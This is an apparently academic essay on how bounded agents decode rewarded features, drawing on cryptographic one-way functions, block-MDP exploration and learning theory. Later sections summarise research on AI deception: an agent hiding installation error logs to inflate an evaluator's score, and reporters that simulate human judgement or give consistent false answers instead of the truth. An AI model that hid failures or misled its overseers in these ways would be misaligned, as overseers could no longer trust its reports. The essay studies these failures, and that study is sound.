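Even when an agent has little space, it is hard to show that it must represent an objective that never changes. Suppose an agent must handle 100 environments and 100 objectives, and each combination calls for a different policy. Storing every policy separately takes 10,000 entries. The agent could instead store 100 world models and 100 objectives, which is 200 components, plus a planner that can combine any model with any objective. With only one objective, the agent would store either 100 policies or 101 components plus the planner. Separating the objective from the rest then saves no space, so any saving must come from the planner's ability to derive long policies from shorter world models.

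Whether a planning agent takes less space than separate policies depends on the sizes of the parts. Suppose a policy takes 500 bits, a world model 300, an objective 100 and the planner 20,000. For 100 environments and 100 objectives, separate policies need 5 million bits and the planning agent needs 60,000. With only one objective, the figures are nearly the same, at 50,000 and 50,100. If the environments were more complicated and each policy took 2,000 bits while the models stayed the same size, the planning agent would be about four times smaller, even with one objective. The planning agent could also handle a new environment by adding a world model, without anyone having to work out a new policy first, an advantage that these figures don't include.

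A limit on circuit size can remove this advantage. Letcher and colleagues cite work by Zhu and colleagues on families of environments in which a circuit for the world model can be exponentially smaller than any circuit for the optimal action values. A planner that computes those values from the model can be unrolled into such a circuit, so it would have to be just as large. In these environments, an agent could have room for an accurate world model and a clear objective but not for the computation that derives the best action from them.

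## What makes an observation map cheap or expensive to invert

Most of the theorems about world models let the agent see the state of the world. An agent that sees only *o* = *g*(*w*) also has to work out the rewarded fact from its observations, and the cost depends on the observation map *g*. There are three cases:

- The map loses the fact, because states with different rewards produce the same observation. No decoder can recover it, and only a probability remains.
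- The map is one-to-one and easy to undo, like an image whose pixels someone has shuffled in a fixed way.
- The map is one-to-one, but nobody knows how to undo it without an enormous amount of computation.

### Observations that lose the rewarded fact

Alex Turner notes in *What You See Isn't Always What You Want* (2019) that many states of the world can produce the same camera image, so a single image often isn't enough to judge whether things are going well. A completely black image could be good or bad, depending on what else is happening. In an example from one reader's summary of the post, a designer who wants a robot to gather all the blue blocks in a room might reward it for having blue in its camera image. This works if the robot can only pick up and move blocks, but not if it also has a brush and blue paint.

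Turner thinks scoring the last few images together wouldn't solve the problem. He thinks richer observations probably ease it, and that it disappears if the agent sees the whole state. He no longer endorses the post's assumption that a reward function specifies a goal, but the point about images doesn't depend on that assumption.

The robot with the paint can calculate its reward exactly, because the reward is a function of the image, but the image doesn't determine whether the designer's goal has been met. The box-filling robot's reward, however, comes from a scale that it can't read. Suppose that of every 100 images that appear to show a full box, 95 come from a real full box and five from a photograph held up to the lens. Then no decoder of any size can be right about more than 95% of these images, and the robot can know at most that its expected reward is 0.95.

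Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, asks what an agent can learn about rewards on hidden states. One can replace the hidden reward with its expected value given the agent's history. This leaves every policy's expected return unchanged, but it can hide how much reward the agent loses through ignorance. In Kosoy's example, an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions and always sees the same observation. One action leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, and the agent has no idea which is which. The starting state is worth ½. With γ = 0.9, an agent that knew the right action would collect ½ + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9.5, while an ignorant agent averages 5 whatever it does. The ignorant agent has no regret under the expected reward, because no policy does better, but its regret under the true reward is 4.5, and experience can't reduce it.

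Kosoy's remedy is to make rewards depend only on differences that some observation could reveal. A state is then defined by the probabilities of everything the agent might observe after each course of action. Suppose a reward varies continuously with these probabilities, and its value for a mixture of states is the weighted average of its values for those states. Kosoy proves that some experiment gives an unbiased estimate of any such reward. Running the experiment can destroy what the agent is trying to make. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box by pulling levers. It can open a shutter to look, but this sets the machinery moving and ruins the paperclips. In another example, a robot must sort gold and silver balls by weight. It sees every ball clearly but must weigh some to learn which metal is heavier.

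The person who assigns the reward may also lack information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies training on feedback from people who see only part of what happened. It proves that, under certain conditions, such training is guaranteed to produce policies that make their performance look better than it is, go to excessive lengths to make a good impression, or both. The reward in this setting depends on what the evaluator believes, so the agent could not predict it from the state of the world alone, even with a perfect decoder for that state.

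### Maps that are easy to undo

Suppose the robot's camera takes images of 100 by 100 pixels, and someone rearranges the pixels of every image in the same way. A decoder needs a list of where each of the 10,000 pixels belongs. At 14 bits per entry, the list takes 140,000 bits, and restoring an image takes 10,000 moves.

Now suppose each number the robot receives is a weighted sum of all 10,000 original pixels. In matrix notation, *o* = *Mw*, where *w* is the original image. If *M* has an inverse, the decoder can store it and compute *w* = *M*⁻¹*o*, which takes 100 million multiplications per image. Finding the inverse takes roughly a trillion operations, but this only has to be done once.

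The robot doesn't need to recover the whole image if its reward depends only on the average brightness of one region. The rewarded feature is then a weighted sum of pixels, *c*·*w*. This equals (*cM*⁻¹)·*o*, so the decoder can store the 10,000 numbers in *cM*⁻¹ and ignore the rest of the inverse. It needs 10,000 multiplications instead of 100 million, and a neural network can do them all in one layer. Whether this is feasible still depends on the agent, because one with room for only 50,000 bits couldn't store the numbers.

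### A map that hides some features and not others

Let the robot's box hold up to 21 blocks, and replace the camera with a display that shows

*o* = 5ˢ mod 23,

the remainder when 5ˢ is divided by 23, where *s* is the number of blocks. The 22 possible values of *s* all give different remainders, so the display always determines *s*. But neighbouring values of *s* can look quite unlike each other. Six blocks give 8, seven give 17 and eight give 16.

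Suppose first that the robot earns a reward when *s* is even. It can check this by raising the displayed number to the 11th power, again keeping only the remainder. If *s* = 2*k*, the result is 5²²ᵏ, which leaves a remainder of 1 because 5²² does. If *s* is odd, the result is 22. For example, with six blocks the robot sees 8 and gets 1, and with seven it sees 17 and gets 22. It can calculate an 11th power in five multiplications by squaring repeatedly.

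If the robot instead earns a reward when *s* is below 11, there is no such shortcut. The values from 0 to 10 appear on the display as 1, 5, 2, 10, 4, 20, 8, 17, 16, 11 and 9, and the values from 11 to 21 appear as the remaining numbers from 1 to 22. At this size, the robot can store a 22-row table and use it to answer this or any other question about *s*. The table stops being practical when we replace 23 with a large prime *p* and 5 with a suitable base *g*.

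| Rewarded feature | Method | Cost for *p* = 23 | Cost for a 2,048-bit prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* is exactly 10 | Compare the display with a stored copy of *g*¹⁰ mod *p* | One comparison | One comparison |
| *s* is even | Raise the display to the power (*p* − 1)/2 | 5 multiplications | At most about 4,100 multiplications |
| *s* is below (*p* − 1)/2 | Look it up in a table | 22 rows | About 10⁶¹⁶ rows |

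The top row matters for an agent with a single target state. A robot that wants exactly ten blocks only has to recognise the 9 that its display shows when there are ten, however hard the map is to invert in general. A one-way map hides features shared by a vast number of states, because the agent can't store the observations that all those states produce.

Blum and Micali (1984), in *How to Generate Cryptographically Strong Sequences of Pseudo-Random Bits*, showed that deciding whether *s* is in the lower half is as hard as finding *s*. (They count *s* from 1 to *p* − 1, which changes the answer only for two easily recognised observations.) Their proof recovers all of *s* using a device that answers only the question about halves.

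Suppose the display shows 21. The 11th power of 21 is 22, so *s* is odd and its last binary digit is 1. Dividing by 5 removes one block from the count and leaves 18. This number has two square roots, 8 and 15, one of which corresponds to half the remaining count. Ordinary methods find both roots quickly but don't show which one is right. The device picks out 8, because only 8 comes from a value of *s* below 11. Repeating the procedure from 8 until the number reaches 1 gives the digits 0, 1 and 1. The digits were found from last to first, so *s* is 1101 in binary and the box holds 13 blocks.

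The procedure uses the device at most once per binary digit of *s*, so if finding *s* is infeasible, building the device is too. Blum and Micali also prove that an unreliable device is enough if it does noticeably better than a coin toss. In that case, the procedure multiplies the observation by random even powers of *g*, runs the device on each result and takes the majority answer.

Finding *s* from *g*ˢ mod *p* is called the discrete logarithm problem. Cryptographers believe solving it is infeasible on classical computers for well-chosen large primes, but nobody has proved this. Blum and Micali cite an efficient method for primes where *p* − 1 has only small prime factors, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could solve the problem for any prime.

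How hard a feature is to recover depends on both the feature and the map. Parity is easy to read through the display but hard to recover through some other maps. The RSA function, which is used in encryption, raises a number *x* to a fixed power modulo the product of two large primes. The last binary digit of *x* determines whether *x* is even. According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, if RSA is hard to undo, guessing that digit from the result is about as hard as recovering the whole of *x*.

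### One-way functions and hard-core predicates

A function *f* is one-way if it is quick to compute but no efficient algorithm, given *f*(*x*) for a random *x*, has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that *f* maps to that value. Much of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, although no one has proved that they exist. A yes-or-no feature *b*(*x*) is a hard-core predicate of *f* if it is quick to compute from *x* but no efficient algorithm can guess it from *f*(*x*) noticeably better than a coin toss. For the display with a large prime, "*s* is in the lower half" is hard-core if the map is one-way, but "*s* is even" is not hard-core.

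No single feature can be hard-core for every one-way function, according to slides from an MIT course. For any candidate *b*, one can take a one-way function *f* and build another that outputs both *f*(*x*) and *b*(*x*). The new function is still hard to invert, but its output includes the feature.

Goldreich and Levin (1989), in *A Hard-Core Predicate for all One-Way Functions*, get around this by choosing the feature at random. The world contains a string *x* of *n* bits and a second random string *r* of the same length, and the observer sees *f*(*x*) and *r*. The feature is the inner product

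*b*(*x*, *r*) = *x*₁*r*₁ + *x*₂*r*₂ + … + *x*ₙ*r*ₙ mod 2.

The string *r* picks out some of the bits of *x*, and the feature is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. If *x* = 1101 and *r* = 1011, the bits picked out are 1, 0 and 1, so the feature is 0. Goldreich and Levin proved that this feature is hard-core whenever *f* is one-way.

A perfect guesser would break *f*. If *r* has a single 1 in position *i*, the feature equals the *i*th bit of *x*, so *n* questions reveal the whole string. The proof is harder for a guesser that is right only slightly more than half the time, perhaps for reasons nobody understands. Goldreich and Levin show how to use its answers to make a short list of candidates that includes *x*. One can then compute *f* for each candidate to see which is right.

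If one-way functions exist, a designer can therefore always build an environment in which observations fully determine the reward but an efficient agent can do no better than guess. Suppose the robot earns 1 for correctly naming *b*(*x*, *r*) and 0 otherwise. An agent with unlimited time earns 1 at every step, while an agent limited to efficient computation earns about ½ on average.

### Stored keys

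Some maps are hard to invert only for an agent that lacks a particular piece of information. In *A simple unpredictable pseudo random number generator*, Blum, Blum and Shub (1986) study a sequence in which each number is the square of the one before it, modulo a number *N* that is the product of two primes. With *N* = 77, the sequence can run 4, 16, 25, 9 and then 4 again. Going backwards from 16 means choosing the right square root from 4, 18, 59 and 73. This is easy for anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11, because they can take the root modulo 7 and modulo 11 separately and combine the results. There is no known efficient way to do it for a large *N* without knowing its factors.

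If *N* has 2,048 bits, one of its factors has about 1,024, which an agent can easily store in its weights as a key. A decoder that searches for the factors has a short program but runs slowly. One that stores the key is fast, but its program is about 1,024 bits longer. A generous cap on description length therefore allows both decoders, while a cap on running time allows only the fast one. As with the encrypted reward from the scale, a stored key helps only while the key stays the same.

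The display based on 5ˢ has no known key of this kind. Blum and Micali noted in 1984 that nobody knew how to build a small circuit that solves the discrete logarithm problem for even one fixed prime, apart from the easy primes already mentioned.

### Hard cases and typical cases

An observation map can be hard to invert for a few states and easy for the rest. If someone multiplies two random whole numbers, the product is even three times out of four, and finding a factor is then trivial. Some products are extremely hard to factor, but an agent that handles only the easy ones may still collect most of the reward, because its average reward depends on how often each state comes up.

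This doesn't help with the discrete logarithm problem when all values of *s* are equally likely. Suppose an agent has a decoder that finds *s* for only 1% of the numbers on the display. Given any number, the agent can multiply it by a random power of *g*, try the decoder on the result, and subtract the exponent from the answer. With *p* = 23, an agent that doesn't recognise 21 might multiply it by 5⁴ to get 15. If the decoder correctly maps 15 to 17 blocks, then 21 stands for 13. The agent will probably succeed within a hundred or so attempts, and it can check any answer by computing *g*ˢ. Blum and Micali call this property random self-reducibility. For any given prime, the problem is therefore either easy for every observation or hard for nearly all of them.

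How hard the map is to invert can depend heavily on the distribution of states. If *p* has 2,048 bits but the box never holds more than 1,000 blocks, a table with 1,001 rows is enough.

### What a longer history adds

A robot that has watched the box from the start may never need to undo the map. Suppose the box starts empty and every dropped block either lands inside or misses. The number on the display is multiplied by *g* when a block lands and stays the same when it misses, so the robot can keep an exact count with one multiplication and one comparison per step. It can then tell whether *s* is in the lower half for a prime of any size. A second robot that arrives later and sees only the current display can't answer the question.

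Acting on the world can replace computation, but it also takes time. The second robot could still take blocks out until the display shows 1, which means the box is empty, and count how many it removed. This works well with at most 21 blocks, but it would take longer than the age of the universe if the number of blocks were comparable to a large prime.

Chess offers a more natural example. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on a large collection of games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the position first. Working out the position from the moves takes only simple bookkeeping, but working out the moves from the position takes a lot of inference. Both formats contain the same amount of information in Shannon's sense. Except at small computing budgets, the models predicted the games less well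 when the position came first.

A history helps an agent only if the agent remembers the relevant part. The robot at the display needs enough memory for a count, which takes 4.5 bits for 22 values and 2,048 bits for a large prime. Kosoy describes a class of rewards for which the agent must remember its entire history of observations. If it forgets some of them, it may never be able to estimate its reward again.

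### When an agent can act on a rewarded feature

Suppose that states come up at random, whatever the agent does, and that a feature φ(*w*) is either 1 or 0. The agent can press a green button or a red one, and it earns 1 if it presses green when φ = 1 or red when φ = 0. Any policy for this task is also a decoder, because reading "green" as 1 and "red" as 0 gives a guess about φ that is right exactly as often as the policy earns its reward. So if no decoder in the agent class is right more than a fraction α of the time, no policy in the class can earn more than α per step on average.

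This makes precise the claim that capacity limits what an agent can pursue. An agent can make its actions depend on a rewarded feature only if a decoder for that feature fits within its class. The decoder may be imperfect, and it may use the whole history. An agent can still bring about a state that it can't detect, as the robot does when it fills its box by counting drops without ever seeing inside.

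The converse is false, because a class may contain an excellent decoder that a given agent doesn't use. Suppose that during training a lamp beside the display lights up whenever *s* is even. The class contains both a policy that watches the lamp and one that calculates the 11th power, and the first earns as much reward with less computation. If the lamp later breaks, only the policy that calculates will still succeed. If *Reward is not the optimization target* is right about how training works, reward may well reinforce the response to the lamp instead of the calculation.

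The decoder also has to fit in the same limited space as everything else the agent needs. An agent with 10,000 bits to spare may do better using them for steadier movements than for a slightly more accurate count of the blocks. Even if a suitable decoder exists, training has to be able to find it.

### Transformers and the cost of depth

A transformer, the neural network used in current language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input adds parallel computation but no successive steps. Theorists have shown that if the precision of the numbers grows only logarithmically with the length of the input, a single pass can be computed by circuits in a class called TC⁰, which have a fixed depth and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input. Their gates compute AND, OR, NOT and majority votes, and can take any number of inputs.

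Some decoders need few operations in total but must do many of them in sequence. Suppose an agent reads a list of *n* instructions for rearranging five different cups in a row, and earns a reward for naming the final order. Following the instructions one at a time takes only *n* simple steps, but each step depends on the result of the one before. If the allowed rearrangements are the 60 that can be made from an even number of swaps, this is the word problem of the group A₅. When *n* is large enough, a circuit of fixed depth can do no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60. For TC⁰ circuits, this result depends on the widely held but unproven belief that circuits of fixed depth are weaker than circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length.

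*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the highest accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can reach on it. The paper distinguishes three kinds of task: those where such circuits fail on at least one input, those where they fail on a fixed share of inputs, and those, like the cup problem, where they can only guess. A one-pass agent's average reward is much less at risk when failures are rare.

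A language model can escape the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each new token becomes part of the input to the next pass, so the model can run as many passes in sequence as it writes tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects results on how much this adds in idealised models. If the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input length, the model remains within TC⁰. With a linear number of steps, it can solve only problems solvable in quadratic time. With a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) credits this last result to Merrill and Sabharwal.

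He and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers, most of them with four layers, on word problems with 8 to 128 elements. Models that learned to write the running result after each element solved problems of every length. When the researchers erased those steps before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without written steps solved short problems but failed on longer ones, and adding layers only raised the length at which they failed. Their success on short problems is consistent with the theorem, which concerns what happens as inputs grow and doesn't rule out a particular network succeeding at a particular length.

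The researchers also erased the reasoning of publicly available models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of math problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning didn't lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing everything. The ceiling is unknown for these problems, so the drop doesn't show how much of the work requires sequential steps. A model trained to reason at length may also be bad at answering without its written reasoning, even when one pass would be enough in principle.

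These results change which features of the display are easy to compute. For a 2,048-bit prime, checking whether *s* is even takes about 2,000 squarings, each using the result of the one before. A laptop can do this easily, but nobody knows a general way to do it in a fixed number of parallel layers. A transformer that writes out its steps could do the squarings one after another. Deciding whether *s* is in the lower half would still be out of reach, because a polynomial number of written steps lets the model compute only what an ordinary computer can compute efficiently.

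### How often sensors resemble one-way functions

Cameras and microphones lose much information, such as whatever is hidden behind an object, but the information they pass on is usually much easier to interpret than the display. Moving a block slightly normally changes the image only slightly, whereas adding one block can change the display from 8 to 17. People also recognise most objects in a fraction of a second, so a fairly fast decoder exists for many features that designers care about. Missing information therefore seems a more common problem for physical sensors than one-wayness, though this is a judgement from familiar cases.

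Very simple processes can scramble information badly. Finzi and colleagues studied cellular automata, rows of cells that are each either 0 or 1 and change at every step based on their own value and those of their two neighbours. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value. This only shifts the row by one cell and flips every value, so it is as easy to undo as a shuffled image. Rule 30 is almost as short, but researchers believe it is one-way. A transformer learned to predict the row produced by eight steps of rule 30 from the initial row as well as is theoretically possible. When it had to predict the initial row from the final one, its predictions stayed worse than the information in the final row would allow. This fits the belief that no efficient decoder exists, but there might be one that the transformer failed to learn.

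The number of steps also matters. When Finzi and colleagues ran the automata for 48 steps on a row of 64 cells, the models learned rule 15 quickly but made no progress on rule 30, even in the forward direction. A sensor that picks up the state of the world only after a long chain of such interactions could be hard to interpret, even though each interaction is simple.

Blum and Micali illustrate a milder difficulty with a coin spinning in the air. Its motion already determines how it will land, but a person who has to bet at that moment can do no better than chance, even with a pocket calculator. With a powerful computer and pictures of the coin, they suggest, the person might win 51% of the time. For many natural features, an agent's decoder may likewise improve gradually as the agent gets more computing power.

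Agents that work on computers encounter candidate one-way functions every day, because people use them to encrypt messages and to store scrambled copies of passwords. If an agent's reward depended on the content of an encrypted file, the agent would do better to look for the key, or for someone who has read the file, than to use its capacity for a decoder.

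## Whether an agent can learn the inverse, and what it learns instead

Training may fail to find a decoder even if the decoder is small and fast. For instance, a decoder that relies on a stored key is useless until training has found the key. Learning a decoder takes experience and computing time, and it can take far more of either than running the finished decoder does.

### Learning a decoder without labels

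Suppose the camera image always determines how many blocks are in the robot's box, but nobody ever tells the robot the number. Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*, show how an agent can sometimes learn to read such images by acting and watching what follows. In their setting, which they call a block Markov decision process (block MDP), a small number of hidden states produce a possibly infinite variety of observations. They make four main assumptions:

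- Each observation can come from only one hidden state.
- The functions the agent can learn include one that sorts the observations correctly by hidden state.
- The agent can reach every hidden state with at least some minimum probability.
- Different hidden states have noticeably different pasts.

The last assumption concerns which state and action probably came just before a given state. Suppose the box held zero blocks or one, the robot either waited or dropped a block, and all four combinations were equally likely. Drops succeed with probability 0.8. If the box is now empty, there is an 83% chance that the robot waited beside an empty box and a 17% chance that it dropped a block and missed. If the box now holds one block, the chances are 40% for a successful drop into an empty box, 50% for waiting beside one block and 10% for a miss beside one block. Du and colleagues measure the gap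 between two such sets of probabilities by adding up the absolute differences, which gives about 1.67 here out of a maximum of 2.

Their algorithm works through an episode one step at a time. Once it can decode the states at one step, it visits them, takes random actions and records the images that follow. It then fits a function that predicts the previous decoded state and action from each new image. Images of the same hidden state have the same past, so the best prediction is the same for all of them. The algorithm groups images with similar predictions, treats each group as a state, and plans a route to every group to collect data for the next step.

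With high probability, the resulting policies reach every hidden state almost as reliably as any policy could. The number of episodes needed grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of an episode, but only logarithmically with the number of candidate functions. It also rises as pasts become more alike or states become harder to reach, and doesn't depend on how many different images there are. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise describes learning the decoder as multiplying the amount of experience needed without changing how it scales overall.

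Du and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated combination locks, where two of the four actions at each step ruin the attempt. Choosing actions at random opens a 15-step lock about once in 33,000 attempts. Ordinary Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, couldn't solve locks of 15 or more steps in 100,000 episodes, even though it had direct access to the hidden states. The decoding algorithm did far better, although it received only noisy observations.

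The algorithm can miss a distinction that matters for reward. Suppose the top block lies red side up or blue side up with equal chance, whatever the robot does. The two cases have identical pasts, so the algorithm puts them in one group even if the scale rewards only red. The robot would have to use another signal, such as the reward, to learn the distinction.

### What the data can determine

Identifiability theory concerns what unlimited data would determine, and up to what transformation. Du and colleagues recover the hidden states up to relabelling. The robot may learn that some images belong to group 7 and that dropping a block there leads to group 8, but nothing in the images marks group 8 as the full box. The robot can get this information by visiting each group, trying each action and averaging the rewards. With 11 groups, two actions and 20 steps, that takes at most 440 averages.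 The robot can then plan with a decoder and a separate table of rewards.

Other quantities are harder to recover. Suppose a block's horizontal and vertical offsets are independent and follow the same normal distribution centred on zero, and the robot observes a rotated version of the pair. Any other rotation would give the same distribution of observations, so the robot can't learn the original directions by watching alone. A robot that could push the block sideways would have more information. A linear decoder can still recover the offsets, because any weighted sum of the original offsets is also a weighted sum of the rotated ones, but the ambiguity undermines a claim that one particular unit in the robot's network represents the horizontal offset.

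### Noisy parity

Data can determine a decoder that no efficient procedure can find. Suppose the world contains a secret string of *n* bits. In each example, the agent sees a random string *u* and one more bit, which is 1 if *u* and the secret both have a 1 in an odd number of positions, as in Goldreich and Levin's hard-core feature. A little more than *n* examples are enough to find the secret by solving linear equations.

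Now suppose noise flips the extra bit slightly less than half the time. Given enough examples, only the true secret will agree with the extra bit noticeably more than half the time, so the examples are still enough to identify it. But trying every candidate means testing 2ⁿ strings, and although faster methods exist, nobody knows an efficient one. Cryptographers call this problem "learning parities with noise". For *n* = 1,000, an agent that already had the secret would need only 1,000 bits to store it and at most 1,000 additions to compute the true parity.

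### When exploring is harder than predicting

Learning the secret is hard even from labelled examples, so this difficulty may come from prediction in general. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024) show in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* that an agent that must gather its own data can face a further difficulty.

In the simplest environment, the hidden state is a bit *b*, the agent chooses a bit *a*, and the next state is *b* + *a* mod 2. To reach state 0 every time, the agent must decode *b* and choose *a* = *b*. Each observation contains a random string *u*, a noisy bit formed by adding *b* to the parity of *u* with the secret, and an encrypted copy of *b* that can be decrypted with the secret. The observation therefore determines the state, and anyone with the secret can easily decode it.

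Suppose the noise leaves the noisy bit unflipped with probability ½ + δ. A learner with labels also receives a guess at *b* that is right with probability ½ + ε. Adding the guess to the noisy bit cancels *b* and leaves an ordinary noisy parity, which is correct with probability ½ + 2δε. An agent without labels has only the two observations from each episode. It can cancel *b* by adding them to its own action, but this combines two noisy bits, so the result is correct with probability only ½ + 2δ². With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.25, the advantage over a coin toss is 0.005 for the learner with labels and 0.0002 for the agent without them. Golowich and colleagues assume that the time needed to find the secret grows faster than any polynomial as this advantage shrinks.

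In this small environment, random actions already reach state 0 half the time, so exploring is harder only if the agent must reach it almost every time. The full theorem uses longer episodes in which random actions explore badly. With *H* steps, *A* actions, *S* hidden states and |Φ| candidate decoders, exploration takes longer than prediction from labels by a factor of at least

(*H* · *A* · *S* · log |Φ|)^*C*,

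and for any constant *C* there is a family of environments where this holds.

Golowich and colleagues also prove that in some environments, an agent that receives rewards and has a ready-made tool for learning from labels still needs exponential time, unless the tool is almost perfectly accurate. Every fixed sequence of actions in these environments leads to the same mix of hidden states, so the agent can't produce labels that would help it tell the states apart. These environments have optimal policies with short descriptions, which a limit on description length would allow. But if certain strong ciphers exist, no efficient training procedure would find such a policy. The compression argument therefore holds only if training both favors short policies and can find them.

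Exploration is no harder than prediction in some common cases, such as when the agent starts with data covering all the states, when episodes last only one step, or when the results of actions are certain. For example, if every drop succeeds, four drops always leave four blocks in the box, so the robot can use its own actions as labels for its images.

Rohatgi and Foster (2025), in *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, show that under a mild condition, the ability to learn functions of two observations, such as the chance that one image followed another, is both necessary and sufficient for exploring a block MDP. If the agent can return to any situation it has already seen, as in a simulator with saved states, learning functions of single observations is enough. Simulators can also provide access to the hidden state during training, and *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) proves that this access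 reduces the computation needed in block MDPs. Whether a robot acquires a decoder may therefore depend as much on the information its designers provide during training as on the size of its network.

The hard environments are artificial, and camera images are unlikely to resemble noisy parities.

### The fact or the evaluator's opinion

An agent that hasn't learned the inverse can still respond to whatever else predicts reward, such as the lamp beside the robot's display. If nothing it can compute predicts the reward, its best policy is to take whichever action has the higher average reward. When a person assigns the reward, the agent can also learn to predict the person's judgement.

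This can happen even if the agent has worked out the fact in question. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera would show after each possible plan. If a thief will put a fake image in front of the camera, an accurate predictor has to take this into account. Another part, the reporter, has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People train the reporter on cases simple enough that they can be sure of the answers.

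Christiano and colleagues compare two reporters that training might produce. The direct translator finds the diamond's location in the predictor's model of the world and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give identical answers in training but disagree once a plan fools the people watching the video. If the training data contains even a few human mistakes, the human simulator scores better because it reproduces them.

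A reward model trained on human scores resembles a reporter that answers only whether an outcome is good. An agent that plans with the equivalent of a human simulator has an internal objective, but that objective is to produce outcomes people would approve of after seeing the video.

### Penalties on length and time

The direct translator and the human simulator both fit the training data, so something else must determine which one training produces. A penalty on length seems to favour the translator, because it needs only a rule for each concept, while the simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. But a more complicated predictor may need longer translation rules without needing a larger model of the person, so the translator may lose this advantage.

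Suppose the simulator's model of the person takes a million bits and the translator needs a rule for each of 50 concepts. If each rule takes 10,000 bits, the translator is half as long as the simulator. If the predictor represents atoms instead of objects and each rule takes 50,000 bits, the translator is two and a half times as long. Training a separate reporter for each question would help, but Christiano and colleagues see no obvious limit on how long even a single rule could become.

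A penalty on computing time also seems to favour the translator, because it might only have to look up an answer, while the simulator must work through its model of a person. But if the predictor has 10 trillion variables, the answer may depend on a great many of them, and simulating the person could be faster.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about this penalty, because people face some very hard inference problems. A simulator would need a lot of time to match a person's best efforts on these, while the translator could reuse what the predictor had already worked out. The training data would have to include problems that the predictor has solved but that would take the simulator a long time. Encrypted messages wouldn't help if neither the predictor nor the simulator could decrypt them.

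They consider three further penalties and find a counterexample to each:

- A penalty for relying on results that the predictor computes late should hurt the simulator, which needs the finished video. But suppose a thief first rigs the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can notice. As soon as the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, though not yet whether it is. A reporter that answers at that point is quick and wrong.
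- A penalty for working with many different predictors should also hurt the simulator, which needs only the video. But a bad reporter could store a description of the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other. This takes little space if the predictor follows a few simple laws, however many variables it has.
- A penalty for inconsistency would catch a reporter that mentions tampering in one case but not in an almost identical case where the tampering is harder to see. But a bad reporter could learn to give consistent false answers, perhaps with less effort than translation would take.

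These counterexamples describe situations that could arise, but don't show that they are likely. Christiano and colleagues were looking for a method that works however training shapes the predictor, and Christiano put the chance that one exists at perhaps 50%. So for a bounded agent, neither a size limit nor a time limit reliably favours the fact over the evaluator's opinion. The outcome depends on whether the agent's model of the world or its model of the evaluator takes fewer resources to use.

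### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Lang and colleagues study a setting where the agent sees the whole state but the evaluator sees only part of it. The evaluator scores the agent by the return they expect, given their beliefs about what happened. Standard training treats these scores as if the evaluator had seen everything.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can hide error messages by adding an option to its command. Suppose the installation works half the time, and that a success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −9 and no attempt 0. An evaluator who sees nothing about the installation in the log thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the agent didn't try. The evaluator therefore scores the log at −1.8. Hiding errors then earns an average score of 2.1,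 against 0.5 for leaving them visible, but the average true value of hiding them is −1.5, which is worse than not trying.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent scores higher the more the evaluator overestimates the result. They call the opposite failure overjustification. If the evaluator is too suspicious of a silent log, the agent may print pages of unwanted detail to prove that it did the work. The earlier theorem, which guarantees at least one of these failures, assumes that the evaluator's observation is a fixed function of the state. It compares a policy that gets the evaluator's highest score, but isn't truly the best, with a truly best policy that scores lower.

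An agent that hides errors need not represent the evaluator's beliefs, because a habit of adding the error-hiding option to every command would earn the same score. Such an agent may still have internalised its training objective, since the reward here measures how good the log looks.

A learner that knew what the evaluator believed could only partly correct for it. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so feedback can reveal only an average value for the two cases. In four small tests, standard training never found the best policy, while training that used a correct model of the evaluator's beliefs found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of these successes to luck.

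### Correcting for what the evaluator missed

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace beliefs about whole sequences of states with beliefs about a few features. An outcome's true value is the sum of its features, each weighted by how much the evaluator likes that feature. The evaluator scores the outcome using the same weights, but applies them to the features they believe are present.

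In one of their examples, an evaluator scores pieces of code that may have a security vulnerability. The last piece has one, but the evaluator doesn't notice it. Suppose the true weights are −10 for a vulnerability, −3 for a syntax error, 1 for simplicity and 2 for validity. The evaluator then gives these scores:

| Code | Vulnerability (believed) | Syntax error | Simplicity | Validity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
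| A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | −5 |
| D | 0 (in fact 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

A learner that assumes the evaluator saw everything will conclude that vulnerabilities have a weight of 0, because D has a vulnerability and still scores 2. If the learner instead knows what the evaluator believed, it can work out the other three weights but learns nothing about the weight of vulnerabilities, so even a large positive value would fit the scores.

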